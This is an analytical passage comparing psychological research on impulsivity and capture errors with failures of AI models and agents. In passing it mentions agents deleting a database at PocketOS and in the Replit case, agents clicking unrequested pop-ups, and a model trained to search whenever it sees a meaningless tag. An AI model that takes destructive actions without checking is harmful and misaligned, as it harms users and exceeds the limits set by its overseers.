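In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) explain capture errors, in which a frequent routine replaces a similar one that the person intended. Their explanation is perhaps the closest thing in psychology to a theory of acting on salient cues. They take an example from the psychologist James Reason, in which a man goes to his garage to drive to work and finds that he has put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket.

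Norman and Shallice propose that people store well-practised actions as schemas, each with conditions that trigger it. The better the surroundings match those conditions, the more activation the schema gains. Competing schemas inhibit one another, and a schema takes control of behaviour when its activation passes a threshold. This process is enough for most everyday actions. A supervisory attentional mechanism can intervene, but only by raising or lowering a schema's activation, not by selecting an action directly.

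A strong enough cue can therefore outweigh supervision. Suppose, ignoring the threshold and inhibition, that the sight of the boots gives gardening an activation of 9, the car gives driving 5, and supervision adds 3 to driving. Driving reaches only 8, so the man gardens. If the boots had given gardening only 7, the same supervision would have been enough to make him drive to work. Norman and Shallice explain in this way why people stumble over colour words in the Stroop task even while attending to the ink.

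The sum is the same as the additive shift in the car-wash sweeps. On this theory, human control is also additive rather than gating, and it works when the supervisory influence is large compared with the cue's. That weakens the common claim that people apply a rule while models merely weigh associations. Cooper and Shallice, in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, later turned the competition among schemas into a working computer model, so the theory is at least precise enough to simulate.

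Norman and Shallice also list situations that call for supervision, including planning, dealing with something that has gone wrong, unfamiliar sequences of actions, danger or technical difficulty, and overcoming a strong habit or temptation. Hidden constraints belong with strong habits, but they are harder to catch. Nothing about a trip to the car wash looks unfamiliar or dangerous, so a person has no reason to resist the habitual answer until they notice it is wrong.

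If supervision failed altogether, the strongest trigger would determine behaviour. Norman and Shallice think this happens after damage to the front of the brain. Patients with such damage may keep sorting cards by an old rule after being told it is wrong, yet they are also easily distracted. The theory explains both by the loss of supervision, which leaves a dominant schema in control but lets several schemas of similar strength take turns.

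Three years later, in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), Lhermitte described five patients who fit this prediction well. When they saw or touched everyday objects, they felt compelled to grasp and use them. He suggested that the frontal lobes normally restrain the parietal lobes, which respond to sights and touches, and that damage to the frontal lobes had removed this restraint.

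However, a doctor who puts a comb in front of a patient may seem to be asking the patient to use it. In *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) avoided this by giving a patient with frontal damage other tasks and drawing no attention to the objects nearby. He picked them up and used them anyway, most often in the short gaps between tasks. Shallice and colleagues call this the incidental form of the behaviour and distinguish it from an induced form that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure.

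The car-wash question raises the same doubt, because asking whether to walk or drive implies that both would make sense. Agents that click on a pop-up nobody mentioned are closer to the incidental form. The resemblance is only in behaviour, since Lhermitte's patients had lost something that other people have, while a model follows a pop-up as a result of its training.

### Quick children, a bat and a ball, and a pecking pigeon

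In the 1960s the psychologist Jerome Kagan studied how long children look before they choose. In his Matching Familiar Figures Test, a child sees a drawing and has to find its exact match among several similar ones. Kagan recorded the time to the first answer and the number of errors. He called children impulsive if they were faster and made more errors than most, and reflective if they were slower and made fewer errors. This contrast, known as reflection-impulsivity, leaves out children who are fast and accurate or slow and inaccurate.

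This test is a good model for testing agents because the child can find the answer only by comparing the pictures. With an agent, the log can replace the time taken as the measure. The log is more informative, since a child can stare at one picture for a minute without comparing it with the others.

Shane Frederick's cognitive reflection test (2005) concerns facts that the person already has. Its best-known question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If x is the price of the ball:

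x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05

The bat-and-ball problem states every fact needed to solve it, and a few seconds of addition would show that the tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong. Almost anyone who gives that answer could do the sum, so the failure looks like a missing check. But someone weak at arithmetic may check and still get it wrong, so the test partly measures numerical skill. The original version is also nearly useless for testing a language model, because the puzzle appears all over the web. A developer would have to change the facts and not just the numbers. If the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, then the ball does cost 10 cents, and a model that still answers 5 cents has responded to the familiar puzzle and missed the changed fact.

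Animals also act on salient cues, even when doing so gains them nothing. When a lever slides into a rat's cage just before food drops into a cup some distance away, some rats go to the cup, but others go to the lever and gnaw it, though the food comes whatever they do. Psychologists call this sign-tracking because the animal approaches the sign of the reward. In a harsher version from the late 1960s, many pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled grain, even though pecking it cancelled the grain.

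The pigeon case involves a cue, an action that the cue favours, and a consequence that should have changed the action but often didn't. The closest machine result is the model that learned to search the web when it saw a meaningless tag, because the tag had accompanied questions where searching helped. In both cases, a signal that accompanied success in training came to prompt an action by itself. Many sign-tracking rats also become attracted to the lever itself and will work to see it, but there is no evidence that the model valued the tag.

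### What a test score would say about a model

Questionnaire and laboratory measures of impulsivity correlate only weakly, which suggests that impulsivity is not a single trait. Van Baal and colleagues describe the correlations between self-reports and choices about delayed money as modest, and the dimensions of impulsivity as largely unrelated. *Off the Cuff* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that questionnaire scores for positive urgency, the tendency to act rashly when in a good mood, relate weakly at best to performance on tasks that require people to suppress a response, ignore distractions or wait for a reward.

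Fu and colleagues suspected that such tasks miss the speed of emotional decisions. In two experiments, 285 people each chose 100 times between a certain win of 10 to 20 cents and a gamble on up to 80 cents. People with higher positive urgency were faster when they took the gamble, but not when they chose the certain win. Other traits, such as sensation seeking, did not show this pattern. The researchers did not manipulate mood, and they left the happiness ratings they had collected out of the analysis, so the result links positive urgency to quick gambles but does not show that emotion caused the speed.

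Questionnaires suit models less well than people. A person can answer an item such as "I finish what I start" by remembering past behaviour. A model starting a conversation usually has no record of its past behaviour, so it answers from its training and the wording of the prompt. That answer may poorly predict what the model would do as an agent, just as Claude Opus 5's good judgment of proposed actions poorly predicted how it acted.

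Delayed-money tasks have a different problem, which is that a choice that looks impatient may be reasonable in the person's circumstances. Taking $100 today over $150 in three months means giving up a return of 50% a quarter, or about 400% a year, but someone with a bill due tomorrow may have good reason to do it. Van Baal and colleagues object that the task removes such circumstances and adds an unrealistic one, a guaranteed profit. They also note that mood, hunger and time of day can influence the choice. A language model receives no money and does not wait three months, so its answer isn't evidence of impatience, though it may show what the model would advise a user to do.

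The remedy van Baal and colleagues propose applies to models better than the tests do. Because a single measurement mixes a person's disposition with the circumstances, they propose tasks that vary the circumstances and record whether behaviour adjusts. Acting hastily when resources are scarce may be a good adaptation, but someone who does so regardless of scarcity probably has a disposition to haste. Paired scenarios use the same method but change only one fact. They are also easier to run on a model, because a researcher can give each version to a fresh copy, whereas a person remembers the first version.

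### Where the comparison holds

Psychologists call a response prepotent when practice has made it come first, as reading does when a person sees a word. Models also make Stroop errors, reading a colour word when they should name the colour it is printed in. The cause is probably similar, since models have also practised reading more than anything else.

Models also resemble people in how they respond to conflict. They score lower on conflicting items, and they tend to do better on a conflicting item when it comes straight after another one. In one small model, some internal features seemed to help it avoid responding to the written word. This is slight evidence that the likeness extends beyond scores, but it is far from showing that models handle conflict as brains do.

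People and models can both fail to use knowledge they have. This is the most important similarity between them and the hardest to establish. A person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem can usually find the mistake when asked for the total. GPT-4 likewise recognised most of its own false claims when asked about them separately. The evidence from probes is less certain for hidden constraints. In both people and models, a separate question can also supply the missing thought, so a right answer afterwards doesn't prove that the knowledge was active at the time.

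Human emotion has no established counterpart in learned systems. A network has to carry information about anger to continue a story about an angry man, and that information could well influence what it does next. But Dana's good mood is a state of her body as well as her mind, and it would have affected whatever she did that afternoon. When an agent writes that it panicked, as in the Replit case, that is not evidence that it was in such a state.

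Long inputs and earlier mistakes explain why models become less accurate over long tasks, so there is no need to assume a state like human fatigue that builds up and requires rest. Correcting the history of a running total largely restored the accuracy of very large models, whereas correcting a tired clerk's earlier entries would not make the clerk less tired. A new conversation also starts with the same weights as the last.

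Craving is a poor comparison for impulsive behavior in a language model, because a deployed model ordinarily receives no rewards. It just tends to produce actions that were rewarded during training. A gambler's craving also rises and falls with time since the last bet, and nobody has established a comparable pattern in a language model.

### The case for the word and the case against it

The best argument for calling the machine behaviour impulsive is that one ordinary meaning of the word is acting without considering the consequences, and people apply it to dogs and toddlers without any theory of the mechanism. The comparison has also been useful in practice because it suggests paired tests, measures of what an agent looked at before it acted, and remedies that don't depend on willpower. Just as someone who overspends can leave their credit card at home, a company can withhold from an agent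 the credentials needed to delete databases.

One objection to calling an agent "impulsive" is that the word also suggests other traits grouped under human impulsivity. Readers may assume that the agent has an urge it fails to restrain, and conclude that it should slow down. But slowing down can make the error more likely, as the misleading-evidence rows in the table show. "Impulsive" also tends to describe a lasting character trait, and models are too inconsistent for that, since a change of wording can reverse a model's answer.

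The word "impulsive" also makes it easy to overlook over-activation, which was the more common error in all ten models tested on CORE-100. People wouldn't normally call it impulsive to drive across the street for a gift card. But a model that recommends driving because the scene resembles others where a car was needed has followed a cue without a check, just like one that recommends walking when a car is needed.

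People often call an act impulsive when they dislike the result. Van Baal and colleagues note that settling the price of a house in under a month counts as impulsive in some places, while in others buyers and sellers normally finish within a day. They argue that an observer can't tell whether an act was impulsive without access to the deliberation behind it, which even the person who acted often lacks. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS is easy to call impulsive because it was fast and disastrous. If the same call had removed an unused test volume, it would have looked efficient, whether or not the agent had checked.
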